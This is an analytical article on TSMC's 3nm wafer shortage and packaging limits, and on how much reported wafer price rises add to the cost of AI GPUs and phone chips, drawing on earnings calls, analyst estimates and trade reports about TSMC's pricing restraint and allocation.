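More 3nm wafers lead to more AI accelerators only if there is enough capacity to package the chips. Most accelerators need CoWoS, TSMC's form of advanced packaging. Phone processors don't, so an AI company that takes over wafers from a phone maker must also find packaging capacity.

In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and wafers as the main limit. They reasoned that TSMC did not need more packaging lines than its wafers could fill, and that it could send some packaging work to outside companies such as ASE and Amkor. Intel was offering its own packaging method, EMIB, which Google and Amazon had begun to adopt to differing degrees.

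However, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called packaging capacity "very tight also" in April. In July he said it was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that chip-testing machines were scarce too.

The main bottleneck may have moved from wafers to packaging between March and July, because TSMC was making more 3nm wafers by then and each additional wafer of AI chips needs packaging. But Wei's April remark came only five weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, so the packaging shortage was probably never as close to easing as the article suggested.

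Wei had some reason to stress the shortage in July. The analyst had asked about competition from a newer version of Intel's packaging method, and Wei replied that he welcomed it because more packaging from others would let TSMC sell more wafers. That answer made the loss of packaging work sound harmless. His account still deserves more weight than the March estimate, because he had said much the same in April and it is awkward for a chief executive to admit that his own company is holding back its customers.

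### How large is the shortfall?

On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he thought everyone listening assumed that demand for 3nm and newer nodes exceeded what TSMC could supply by 30% to 50%. He asked whether the true number was much larger. Wei declined to give a number and said only that it was "a very big gap".

For 3nm alone, a shortfall of 30% to 50% on a capacity of 180,000 wafers a month would be 54,000 to 90,000 wafers a month. That is the output of two to four factory phases of the size the expert gave. The four new factories could cover it, but only if demand did not grow before they reached full output. This is only a rough estimate, because the percentages were an analyst's guess at what other analysts believed.

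Wei's wording doesn't help much in judging the size of the gap either. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported that in early June, after the annual shareholders' meeting, he had called supply only "a little bit tight", although he also called the year's growth "insane". The gap can hardly have grown from small to very big in six weeks.

TSMC cannot measure the shortfall just by adding up what its customers ask for. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He said this was because chief executives have to be aggressive.

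Suppose Nvidia and Google each expect to supply the same new data centre. Without exaggerating, both will ask TSMC for enough wafers to fill it, but only one will need them. A shortage can inflate orders further, because a customer that expects to receive less than it orders has a reason to order more than it needs. Some of this demand would disappear as soon as wafers became easier to get.

TSMC makes its own estimate of demand. It looks at the whole market as well as each customer's orders, and it talks to the cloud providers that will use the chips. It also checks the progress of data centre buildings and server racks to make sure that chips won't end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to the United States to look at construction sites and power supplies. According to 박, its estimate of demand still exceeded supply after it allowed for limits on electricity and on its customers'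 finances.

This is good evidence that the shortage is real, though not of its size. TSMC benefits when investors believe demand is strong, but it is also spending more than $60 billion in a year to meet that demand, and it would be among the first to suffer if demand fell short.

In January, Wei said he did not know whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row. In July, he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but could not rule out a dip along the way.

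When TSMC reported its results on 15 October, Asian chip shares were falling because investors were worried about interest rates, the financing of data centres and calls to slow AI development. TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand. It raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44%, from slightly above 40% in July, and said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

Two new 3nm factories open in 2027, but too late to keep supply from tightening that year. The one in Tainan starts in the first half and the one in Arizona in the third quarter, and both will take a year or two to reach full output. A wafer also needs several months to become a finished chip, so most of what these factories add will reach customers in 2028 or later, while AI companies want more chips in 2027.

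## How much would a 15% rise add to the cost of a chip?

If a 3nm wafer costs $20,000, a 15% rise adds $3,000. Spread over the chips on the wafer, that is about $5 for a phone processor and between $94 and $470 for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which reportedly sells for $55,000. The GPU range is wide because outsiders don't know how much of a wafer each working GPU uses.

### Where the $20,000 comes from

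The best published source for the $20,000 figure is probably EE Times, an electronics trade publication. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) reports that EE Times put a 3nm wafer at around that price in early October 2025. By then TSMC had been making 3nm wafers in volume for almost three years, and many companies had bought them.

But the $20,000 figure is much older than that. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer* relayed it before Apple had adopted the process, and Patel and Ahmad rejected it at the time. TSMC has since introduced cheaper versions of 3nm and, by most accounts, raised its prices. The figure may have stayed the same because these two changes cancelled out, or because journalists kept repeating the old rumour.

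TechInsights sells a more detailed estimate, which it builds up from the cost of making the wafer, but only subscribers can see the price.

### Does it fit TSMC's accounts?

An outsider can estimate the average price of a 3nm wafer by dividing TSMC's 3nm revenue by the number of 3nm wafers it probably sold. TSMC's *2026Q2 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) put that revenue at NT$320.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or 30% of wafer revenue. Wafers made up 84.5% of total revenue, which TSMC (2026) also reported in dollars, as $40.20 billion. At the implied exchange rate, 3nm wafers brought in about $10.1 billion.

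The number of wafers is not public, so the estimate uses reported capacity. Commercial Times put this at around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 and 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter, according to TrendForce. Three months at the second-quarter rate is 480,000 to 525,000 wafers, which gives a price of $19,300 to $21,100 per wafer.

That figure is close to $20,000, but it doesn't account for the time a wafer spends in the factory. If an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to make, the ones TSMC delivered in the second quarter entered production between mid-November and late March, when capacity was mostly still about 130,000 wafers a month. Dividing by that capacity gives $26,000 per wafer.

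The table repeats both calculations for the first three quarters of 2026. The first-quarter revenue comes from a copy of TSMC's accounts published by FinancialReports (2026). *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported total third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion and a 3nm share of 33%. The dollar amount in the table assumes that wafers again made up 84.5% of the total.

| Quarter of 2026 | 3nm revenue | Price implied by capacity in the same quarter | Price implied by capacity about a quarter earlier |
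|---|---|---|---|
| First | $7.8 billion | $20,000 | $20,000–21,600 |
| Second | $10.1 billion | $19,300–21,100 | $26,000 |
| Third | $13.0 billion | $24,100–27,100 | $24,800–27,100 |

Both methods show the price jumping by about 25%, but in different quarters. No reported price rise is that large in a single quarter, so at least part of the jump must come from errors in the number of wafers. Adding the three quarters together reduces the effect of timing and gives an average price of $21,300 to $22,900 using capacity from the same quarter, or $23,700 to $25,200 using the earlier capacity.

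Shipment figures help somewhat in choosing between the two methods. Dolphin Research's *No 'blowout'; just 'ok.' Can TSM still carry the AI narrative?* (2026) reported that TSMC shipped 4.34 million wafers of all kinds in the second quarter, about 163,000 more than in the first. Revenue from 2nm was about $1 billion, which would be 34,000 wafers at the rumoured price of $30,000. If shipments of everything else stayed the same, the remaining 129,000 were additional 3nm wafers. That would bring 3nm shipments from 390,000 in the first quarter to 519,000 in the second, at about $19,500 each.

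But shipments of other wafers probably changed too. TSMC's revenue from 16nm and older processes rose by about 3%, and because those wafers are cheap, a small increase in revenue can mean tens of thousands more of them. So some of the 129,000 wafers were probably older products, which would mean fewer 3nm wafers at a higher average price.

All these calculations also depend on the newspaper's capacity figures, which can differ from actual output. TSMC converts 5nm machines to 3nm and shares work between nodes, so the number of wafers it can finish changes during a quarter. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run above its rated 3nm capacity in the second half of the year, which would make the real third-quarter price lower than the table shows. If the expert in Global Semi Research's summary was right that capacity had already passed 150,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, the first-quarter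 estimate falls to about $17,300 or less.

The result is also an average across all versions of 3nm and all customers, so the accounts wouldn't show it if Apple paid $18,000 and a small AI company paid $25,000.

The accounts therefore support a price of about $20,000 per wafer but don't rule out $25,000. The higher price would also reconcile the conflicting rumours about 2nm. The calculations below use $20,000 because it is the usual estimate and easy to scale. At $25,000, every dollar amount for the wafers would be 25% higher.

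### What the reported rises add up to

A 15% increase raises the price of a wafer from $20,000 to $23,000. A further increase of 5% to 10% in 2027 would bring it to between $24,150 and $25,300. Together, the two increases would add $4,150 to $5,300, or 21% to 26.5%.

This assumes that $20,000 was the price just before the increase. If TSMC had already raised it by 5% in January 2026, each of these prices would be 5% higher.

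The rise may also have been smaller. Culpium thought increases of 5% to 10% were more likely, which would reduce the added cost per chip by one-third to two-thirds.

### How many chips fit on a wafer

The cost per chip depends on how many dies fit on a wafer. A common approximation is:

N = πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

Here N is the number of dies, d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres (300 for all of TSMC's advanced nodes), and S is the area of one die in square millimetres.

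The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. This is too high because dies are rectangles, and those that cross the wafer's round edge are useless. The second term subtracts an estimate of this loss. For a square die, √(2S) is the length of the diagonal, so the term equals the number of diagonals that would fit around the wafer's circumference.

The formula gives 89 of Nvidia's 608 mm² AD102 graphics dies per wafer, close to the figure of about 90 that Tom's Hardware cited from online calculators. Both figures are slightly too high for a real factory if they leave out the narrow lanes between dies where the saw cuts and the unusable rim of the wafer.

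An AI die of 800 mm² is close to the largest that a scanner can print in a single exposure. For a die of that size, the first term gives 88 dies and the second subtracts 24, leaving 64 after rounding down. At $20,000 a wafer, each die costs about $313, and a 15% rise adds $47. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has two dies, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, so if each is about 800 mm², the rise adds $94 to the GPU.

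A phone processor of 100 mm² is much smaller, so about 640 fit on the wafer. Each costs about $31, and the 15% rise adds just under $5. If TSMC charged makers of phone chips only 5% more, the increase DigiTimes had expected for them in 2026, the rise would add about $1.60.

Large dies cost more per square millimetre because they waste more of the wafer's edge. An 800 mm² die has eight times the area of the phone processor but costs ten times as much, even before accounting for defects.

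### What defects change

Defects make the difference between the two chips much larger. If they fall at random across the wafer, a bigger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the Poisson model, the share of working dies is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre.

The next table shows how much a 15% rise on a $20,000 wafer adds to the cost of each working chip. The defect rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the added cost depends on them.

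| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 800 mm² die | Added to a two-die GPU | Yield of a 100 mm² die | Added to a phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $94 | 100% | $4.70 |
| 0.05 | 67% | $140 | 95% | $4.90 |
| 0.1 | 45% | $209 | 90% | $5.20 |
| 0.2 | 20% | $464 | 82% | $5.70 |

The phone chip's additional cost hardly changes, but the GPU's more than doubles at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A rate between 0.05 and 0.1 seems plausible for a process as mature as N3P, so the GPU would cost $140 to $209 more.

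The model underestimates the share of GPU dies that Nvidia can use because it counts only those without any defect. A GPU die contains many copies of the same computing unit, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip.

When a GPU fails after TSMC has joined its dies and memory, the good silicon in it is wasted, which raises the silicon cost of each GPU that works. If one package in ten failed, that cost would rise by about 11%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, includes these losses in its model of what accelerators cost.

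### A much higher estimate from SemiAnalysis

We can also estimate the cost from an analyst's estimate of how many GPUs a given number of wafers would produce. Chiam and colleagues estimated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 2026 supply, the roughly 109,000 wafers freed could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs.

On those numbers, each GPU needs about 0.16 of a wafer. A 15% rise then adds about $470 to the cost of each GPU, five times the $94 from the formula. Because 0.7 million is rounded, the result could be from about $440 to $500.

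They also estimated that the same wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. Each TPU would therefore use 0.07 of a wafer, and a 15% rise in the wafer price would add about $220 to its cost.

Yield alone can't explain the gap. If each GPU uses 0.16 of a wafer, a wafer produces only about six finished GPUs, or 13 working dies out of 64. That 20% yield would be far too low for a 3nm process in its fourth year, especially when Nvidia can sell dies with some faulty parts.

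The estimate may also include the other 3nm chips that a GPU needs, which are a share of the network switches and half a Vera CPU, since there is one Vera for every two Rubins. Chiam and colleagues count such chips in their total for AI demand, but they mention only accelerators when they give the figure of 0.7 million GPUs, so it is unclear whether that figure accounts for the other chips.

Even this may not explain the whole difference. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the GPU's own dies take about 0.07 of a wafer. The remaining 0.09 would be enough for two and a half more working dies of 800 mm². Half a CPU and a share of the switches probably need less than that, so SemiAnalysis may also have assumed larger losses in production and packaging.

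Epoch AI's estimate for the previous generation supports the lower numbers for the GPU alone. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the logic silicon at less than 15% of the B200's production cost, or under $960. The B200, a Blackwell chip, also joins two very large dies but uses a process from the 5nm family. Tom's Hardware listed a rumoured price of $16,000 for a 5nm wafer, so moving the same dies to a $20,000 wafer would raise their cost to at most $1,200 if the yield stayed the same. A 15% rise would then add at most $180.

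The best estimate for the GPU's own silicon is therefore $140 to $210. The $470 figure is more useful as an upper estimate for all the 3nm silicon Nvidia needs to sell one more GPU.

### How this compares with the price of an accelerator

Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia plans to charge large cloud providers $55,000 for each Rubin GPU and $5,000 for each Vera CPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. The press got the estimate from a social media post, and Nvidia's actual prices are confidential.

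Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* relays a separate estimate that the parts for a "superchip" of two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU cost $38,902, or about $19,450 per GPU. Memory accounts for 62% of that cost.

| Assumption about the silicon | Added by a 15% rise | Share of the cost of parts | Share of the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 800 mm² dies, no defects | $94 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
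| Two 800 mm² dies, 0.1 defects per cm² | $209 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| SemiAnalysis's wafers per GPU | $470 | 2.4% | 0.9% |

So even the highest estimate is less than 1% of the selling price. If a wafer cost $25,000 instead of $20,000, that estimate would be just over 1%.

Epoch AI's figures for the wider market support the same conclusion. Logic dies made up 13% to 14% of component spending on chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon throughout 2024 and 2025, so a 15% rise in the cost of those dies would add about 2% to total component spending. This calculation needs no assumptions about die size, but many of the chips it covers used older nodes, and the figures end before most of the AI industry had moved to 3nm.

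By the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of the same component spending, up from 52% at the start of 2024. A modest change in memory prices therefore affects an accelerator's cost more than the whole reported rise in wafer prices. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. According to TrendForce, the investment research firm Bernstein forecast that HBM4 would cost $53 per gigabyte by 2027. At that price, the memory in each GPU would cost about $15,300. A 3% increase, or $1.63 per gigabyte, would add about $470 per GPU, as much as the reported rise in wafer prices.

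Packaging costs less than memory but probably more than the logic dies. For a B200, Epoch AI estimated $1,100 for packaging, $2,900 for memory and less than $960 for the logic dies. If TSMC also raised its packaging prices by 15%, a B200 would cost another $165, about as much as the wafer increase adds to a Rubin.

The same is true of whole racks, which is how cloud providers buy these GPUs. A rack holds 72 Rubins, so at $470 each the 15% rise would add about $34,000. Morgan Stanley estimated the price of the rack at about $7.8 million, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*, and Bernstein put it as high as $9.1 million. The added $34,000 would be about 0.4% of the lower price.

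Morgan Stanley's total includes about $2 million for memory, more than five times as much as in the previous generation of racks. That increase is about $1.6 million, nearly 50 times what the higher wafer prices would add. Nvidia may respond by halving the memory attached to each Vera CPU, according to TrendForce.

These estimates of memory cost differ considerably. TrendForce cites a parts cost of $2.1 million for the whole rack, with memory at about 29%, or roughly $610,000. Digital Citizen's breakdown implies $875,000 for the memory in the superchips alone. The analysts may have used different memory prices or counted different parts. Even $610,000 is 18 times the increase in wafer cost.

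For a phone, the extra $5 is about half a percent of the $999 Apple charged for the iPhone 14 Pro when the $20,000 rumour first appeared. The increase for the GPU is a similar share of its price.

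## Why does TSMC raise prices in steps when it could charge more?

When customers want more chips than TSMC can make, it mostly keeps its prices lower and chooses whom to serve, rather than raising prices until enough customers give up. Even the largest reported 3nm rise, 15%, is small for a company whose customers may want 30% to 50% more advanced wafers than it can supply.

By a rough calculation, TSMC might have to charge about six times as much for a wafer to end the shortage. On SemiAnalysis's estimate, a Rubin GPU needs about 0.16 of a wafer, or $3,100 of silicon at $20,000 a wafer, and Nvidia reportedly charges $55,000 for it. Suppose buyers want 30% more GPUs than the wafers allow, and would spend the same total amount at any price. The GPU's price would then have to rise by 30%, or $16,500, for demand to match supply. If the whole increase came from the wafer price, a wafer would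 cost about $125,000.

The actual price would probably be well below that, because phone makers would give up their wafers before it got that high. But silicon is such a small part of a GPU's price that a 15% rise would hardly reduce AI companies' orders. TSMC would earn more but would still have to decide who gets the wafers.

### What TSMC has said in public

On 4 June 2026, a week after the Commercial Times report, someone at TSMC's annual shareholder meeting asked whether the company could raise its prices. According to Daily Sabah, Wei answered, "I'd like to do that," and added that TSMC still needed to make money. He went on, "We don't want to suddenly raise prices like memory companies do." He said such increases were not sustainable and that TSMC was not that kind of company.

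He was partly joking. Money Weekly, a Taiwanese magazine, reported that he raised his hand steeply to show how memory prices had risen, which made the shareholders laugh, and then assured them that he wasn't criticising anyone. Afterwards he told reporters, "I envy their 80% gross margins, but I would never do that," according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*.

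When Wei said "I'd like to do that", he was mainly ruling out a sudden, very large price rise, although the quote sounds like notice of a rise when read out of context. A rise of 15% would be consistent with everything he said.

Wendell Huang, the finance chief, took the same position that day in an interview for BBC News' *World's largest chipmaker does not rule out price rises as costs increase* (2026). He said TSMC would not suddenly raise prices "fourfold, fivefold", and that "we reflect our value", meaning its technology and manufacturing. He also confirmed that inflation had raised its costs. The interviewer had asked only whether TSMC was likely to charge customers more. PC Gamer's *The BBC quizzed chip maker TSMC on the possibility of increased prices* pointed out that Huang's answer did not exclude a twofold or threefold rise. Culpium later quoted "does not rule out" as Huang's own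 words, but the phrase is close to the BBC's description of his answer.

When Culpium asked about price rises in June, TSMC replied that it does not comment on pricing and that its strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic". Culpium took this as a tacit admission, which is a stretch. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes* (2026) shows that TSMC gave almost the same answer a month later about a different report. The reply seems to be standard, and TSMC would probably give it whether or not a report was true. "Strategic, not opportunistic" most naturally means that TSMC sets prices for the long term and does not exploit a temporary shortage.

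Wei gave his fullest explanation on the July earnings call, when an analyst from JPMorgan asked about profitability. He said that the higher the margin the better, but that TSMC was its customers' partner and he did not want to "squeeze them out from the market." He joked that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said customers could not survive such an increase. He said TSMC would earn enough to keep expanding, which was good for customers too.

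TSMC has raised prices more sharply in earlier shortages. By July 2022 it had told clients to expect a single-digit rise for 2023, less than a year after its largest increase in a decade, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Intel plans price hikes on broad range of products* (2022). So its restraint has limits, although even that earlier increase came far short of doubling prices.

### What the memory makers did

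Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron raised their prices by 65% to 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Culpium, and some of them roughly doubled their gross margins. TSMC would need more than ten years of 5% annual rises to match the lower figure. TechNews noted in June that Samsung and SK Hynix had each earned more than TSMC in a single quarter.

That success seems to have changed the mood at TSMC. Culpium's sources said that senior leaders had been telling the sales and business development teams since early 2026 to find ways to charge more. Managers reportedly told them that TSMC had watched the memory makers charge higher prices and wanted a share. The teams were to justify the increases by the value of TSMC's technology.

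This account comes from one journalist, who says he spoke to multiple people over several months but names none of them. It is still better evidence about TSMC's motives than the May report because it describes instructions inside the company. It also fits what the executives say in public. Wei has said more than once that he envies the memory makers' margins, and Huang's "we reflect our value" resembles the argument sales staff were reportedly told to use.

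Culpium's account and Wei's are partly compatible. A company can want more money because the companies around it are making more, and still decide to raise its prices gradually. But if Culpium is right, TSMC wanted to charge more at least partly because it saw what the market would pay, which is hard to reconcile with Wei's claim that its pricing is "not opportunistic".

TSMC also has more to lose than a memory maker from a sudden price increase. Most memory chips are standard products, so buyers can switch suppliers as prices change. A memory maker that keeps prices low in a shortage can expect little loyalty when the shortage ends, so it has good reason to earn as much as it can before prices fall. A TSMC customer, by contrast, designs its chip for one TSMC process and chooses that process years before it needs the wafers.

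### Could customers survive a much higher price?

Wei's claim that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price increase is true of only some of them. The table applies such increases to the two chips from the cost estimates above, starting from $20,000 a wafer and ignoring defects in the phone chip.

| Wafer price | Added to a Rubin GPU | Added to a phone processor |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | $3,100 | $31 |
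| Four times as high | $9,400 | $94 |
| Five times as high | $12,500 | $125 |

Nvidia could afford to pay TSMC much more. By the estimate given earlier, the parts of a Rubin GPU cost about $19,450, which leaves about $35,500 of the selling price. A fivefold increase in the wafer price would take about a third of that, so the GPU would remain very profitable even if Nvidia passed none of the increase on to its customers.

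An extra $94 to $125 per chip would badly hurt companies that design phone processors. Phone makers are already paying far more for memory, and many would cancel orders or go back to an older process. AI chip startups might not survive the increase, because they lack Nvidia's margins and cash.

This supports Wei's remark about squeezing customers out of the market. AI companies would outbid almost everyone else for 3nm wafers, forcing out the phone and PC makers that paid for the node's early years. Non-AI customers were on course to use about 0.8 million 3nm wafers in 2026. If demand for 3nm exceeds supply by 30% to 50%, the gap is about 0.55 to 0.9 million wafers. To close it, TSMC might have to drive out most of those customers.

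But TSMC negotiates with each customer separately, so it could charge Nvidia twice as much without raising prices for phone companies. DigiTimes had reported a milder version of this for 2026, with larger increases for AI processors than for phone chips. The weakness of some customers therefore can't explain why the strongest ones pay so little more.

### Do rising costs explain the increases?

TSMC faces higher machine prices and other rising costs. In July, Huang expected the start of 2nm production to reduce the gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, because a new node has high costs and low output at first. He expected the factories abroad to reduce it by another 2 to 3 points in their early stages and 3 to 4 points later.

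TSMC's gross margin nevertheless rose steeply, from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 62.3% in the fourth (transcript in MarketBeat, 2026), 66.2% in the first quarter of 2026 and 67.7% in the second. Production costs per $100 of sales therefore fell from $40.50 to $32.30 in nine months, a drop of about a fifth.

Part of the improvement came from the exchange rate. TSMC earns mostly US dollars but has many of its costs in Taiwan dollars. Its revenue figures imply that the US dollar rose from about NT$29.9 to NT$31.6 over the period. Even if all its costs were in Taiwan dollars, this rise would explain only about 2 of the 8 points. A price increase of 5% in January would explain roughly another 2. Most of the rest probably came from cheaper production and fuller factories, the reasons TSMC gave for the second quarter.

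So if rising costs explain TSMC's price rises in mid-2026, they were future costs, since its margin had not yet been squeezed and most of the burden from 2nm was still to come. That burden arrived in the third quarter, when the margin slipped to 66.4%, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported. That was still about 7 points higher than a year earlier. The factories abroad also cost less than feared in 2026. By October, TSMC expected them to take just under 2 points off the year's margin, according to 张, though it still forecast 3 to 4 points over the next few years.

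The size of the price rise these costs could justify depends on whether TSMC wants to recover the extra money it spends or restore its profit margin. A loss of 3 to 4 percentage points means that each $100 of sales carries $3 to $4 more in costs, so TSMC would need to raise prices by 3% to 4% across all its products to recover the money. To return the margin to 67.7%, it would need to raise them by 9% to 12%, because at that margin revenue must grow by about $3 for every extra $1 of cost.

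The 3nm node brought in about a quarter of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter, so the reported 15% price rise would add 3.8% to total revenue if it applied to every 3nm customer. That would roughly cover the cost of the 2nm ramp-up but restore only about a third of the lost margin. TSMC has not said that it sets 3nm prices to offset the cost of 2nm. If it does, 3nm customers are paying for the 2nm ramp-up, though many of them don't use that node yet.

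Culpium estimated that an average price rise of 5% on advanced nodes in the second half of 2026 could add 2 percentage points or more to the full-year gross margin. That estimate looks too high. On Culpium's own figures, the rise would apply to about $70 billion of sales and bring in an extra $3.5 billion. That is about 2% of the year's revenue, but because revenue grows too, the margin would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points.

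### Does TSMC need the money for new factories?

Wei answers the charge that TSMC already earns plenty by saying that its profits pay for expansion. TSMC expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. Analysts' forecasts for its 2027 spending average about $75 billion, according to 张, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

Customers have some reason to accept this argument because they want more wafers. A customer that pays 5% more today helps fund new capacity that could shorten its own wait, though it has no guarantee that TSMC will spend the money on the node it needs.

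But TSMC could already pay for the expansion at its existing prices. In the second quarter of 2026, its operations generated about NT$783 billion in cash. It spent NT$496 billion of that on factories and equipment and NT$156 billion on dividends, leaving NT$131 billion. In the third quarter, operations generated about NT$920 billion. If TSMC spent $90 billion a year, the highest of those forecasts, it would spend about NT$716 billion a quarter. The third quarter's cash would cover that and the same dividend, with almost NT$50 billion left.

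The investment argument is stronger as a defence against a downturn. Factories that TSMC starts in 2026 will open in 2028 or 2029, when demand may be weaker. If sales fell by a quarter, cash from operations would fall, but TSMC would still have to pay many of the bills for half-built factories. High margins in good years make it safer to build for customers who may later cancel. This supports a high margin in general, but it doesn't show that 67% is too low, and customers can't work out from public figures how much margin is enough.

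### What TSMC gains by holding back

TSMC's best reason for restraint is that it sells to the same customers at each new node. TSMC says it and a customer need more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. By the time a chip is in production, the customer has spent heavily on a design that works only on TSMC's process and can't move it quickly, so TSMC could demand almost any price.

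Economists call this the hold-up problem. A customer that expects a supplier to exploit it later will hesitate to commit, or will pay for a second supplier as insurance, even an inferior one. In 2026, chip designers were already choosing a process for 2028 and beyond. TSMC needed them to pick A14, the node after 2nm, and said that more customers were taking part in its development than had for 2nm at the same stage. If TSMC doubled the price of 3nm, it would collect the extra money for two or three years, but it would also show those customers what to expect from A14. How much of their business they could move elsewhere is a separate question, but even a poor alternative becomes attractive if the price difference is large enough.

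In *Prices and Quantities* (1981), the economist Arthur Okun distinguished auction markets, where the price moves until supply meets demand, from "customer markets", where buyers return to a seller they trust. A seller in a customer market risks losing regular buyers if it takes advantage of a shortage, so its prices tend to follow its costs more than demand. Memory chips fit the description of an auction market fairly well, and TSMC's wafers that of a customer market.

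In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked members of the public about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called it unfair. People were much more willing to accept an increase that covered higher costs. Nvidia's purchasing managers care more about supply than fairness, but the finding helps explain why a company with record margins would talk about inflation and value when it raises prices, and avoid mentioning the shortage.

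Raising prices gradually also protects TSMC if AI demand falls. An auction would leave it with a handful of very rich AI customers and few others. In July, when an analyst raised the risk of depending on TSMC's largest customers, Wei said he wasn't worried because many new companies were entering the AI industry. Those companies are among those a sudden increase would hurt most, so his answer makes more sense if TSMC keeps its prices at a level they can afford.

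TSMC can also earn more without sharply raising the price of any one node. On the January call, an analyst noted that TSMC's average price per wafer might rise by around 20% for the second year running. Huang answered that each new node has its own price, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Addresses Speculations of a 20% Wafer ASP Increase* (2026). When customers move from 5nm to 3nm or 2nm, TSMC's average price rises even if its list prices stay the same. TSMC can also charge extra for volume beyond a customer's forecast, and Nikkei reported in July that it would.

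By October, TSMC had become more open about its bargaining power. Wei told analysts that pricing was flexible and would depend on the technology and on where TSMC made the wafer, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). In 张's transcript, he also said that the growing value of semiconductors gave both TSMC and its customers more chances to "capture value". *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply chain sources considered this new tone more important than the record earnings. Pricing by location would let TSMC charge the higher cost of Arizona production only to customers who buy wafers made there.

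### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

TSMC doesn't use price to decide who gets its wafers, so it has to allocate them itself. 郑 reported that in October Wei still called the gap between supply and demand large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests.

Wei described the method most clearly on the July call, when he said TSMC was working with customers "to allocate the wafer, the supply to balance the CPU, GPU, XPU's ratio", where XPU means a custom AI chip. This is strong evidence that TSMC rations wafers and considers the mix of chips as well as the size of each order. Rationing this way has a practical advantage over an auction, in which GPU makers might outbid everyone else for wafers and then have to store some GPUs for lack of CPUs.

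The evidence that AI customers come first is weaker. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI's share of 3nm output is rising fast, and TechNode reported in January that TSMC was slowing new 3nm projects and steering clients towards 2nm. Both would fit a policy of keeping 3nm wafers for AI companies. But phone makers had their own reasons to use fewer 3nm wafers, so AI's share might have grown without one. Wei publicly promises all customers as much support as possible.

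TSMC's checks on data centres could also affect who gets wafers. It would be sensible for TSMC to give fewer wafers to a customer whose building is delayed. Wei has confirmed that the checks happen, but he did not say that TSMC uses them this way.

Such checks have some of the effect of a higher price, since at $125,000 a wafer a company would order only what it could use soon.

In November 2026, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) described a stricter system, citing the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji. According to its unnamed industry sources, TSMC now considers a customer's finances and the progress of its data centres when allocating capacity. It reportedly sets each customer a credit limit based on its balance sheet, any past defaults, its industry position and its prospects, and requires cash for any part of an order above that limit.

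For example, a customer with a $500 million credit limit that wanted $800 million of wafers would have to pay $300 million in cash. It could pay the rest on normal terms, which probably means about a month after the bill, since customers owed TSMC 29 days of sales at the end of June. Those unpaid bills came to almost $13 billion, so TSMC has good reason to care who owes it money.

The report is weak evidence for the details because TechSpot got it second-hand from unnamed sources. The general idea is plausible, since suppliers commonly set credit limits, and TSMC already takes some payments in advance and looks into cloud providers' finances. The new claim is that a customer's credit now affects its place in the queue.

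If TSMC asks customers to pay early, the terms favour companies such as Google and Amazon over young chip designers, even at the same wafer price. Suppose a start-up has to pay when it places its order, instead of a month after delivery. The wafers spend 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, so the start-up pays 18 to 24 weeks earlier. If it borrows at 10% a year, the interest adds 3.5% to 4.6% to the cost of those wafers, nearly as much as one of TSMC's yearly price rises. The start-up can't expect TSMC to lend it the money. Wei was asked in July whether TSMC would invest in or finance AI companies, as some of its customers do, and said that so far it did not.

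## Did the reported rises happen?

Later reports agree that TSMC would charge more for 3nm wafers, but none confirms a 15% rise in the second half of 2026. For 2027, Nikkei Asia reported a rise of 5% to 10%, the same as the May report. TSMC has confirmed neither rise, and its results for July to September 2026 are consistent with either a 15% increase or no increase.

### June and July: a wider rise, then a later date

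The first new evidence came on 23 June, when Culpium reported price increases on 7nm and every later node. Its sources said that some clients were already paying more and that TSMC had told the rest to include the higher price in their purchase orders. AI Brief had made nearly the same claim three weeks earlier, and that claim may have been right, although AI Brief wrongly attributed it to TrendForce.

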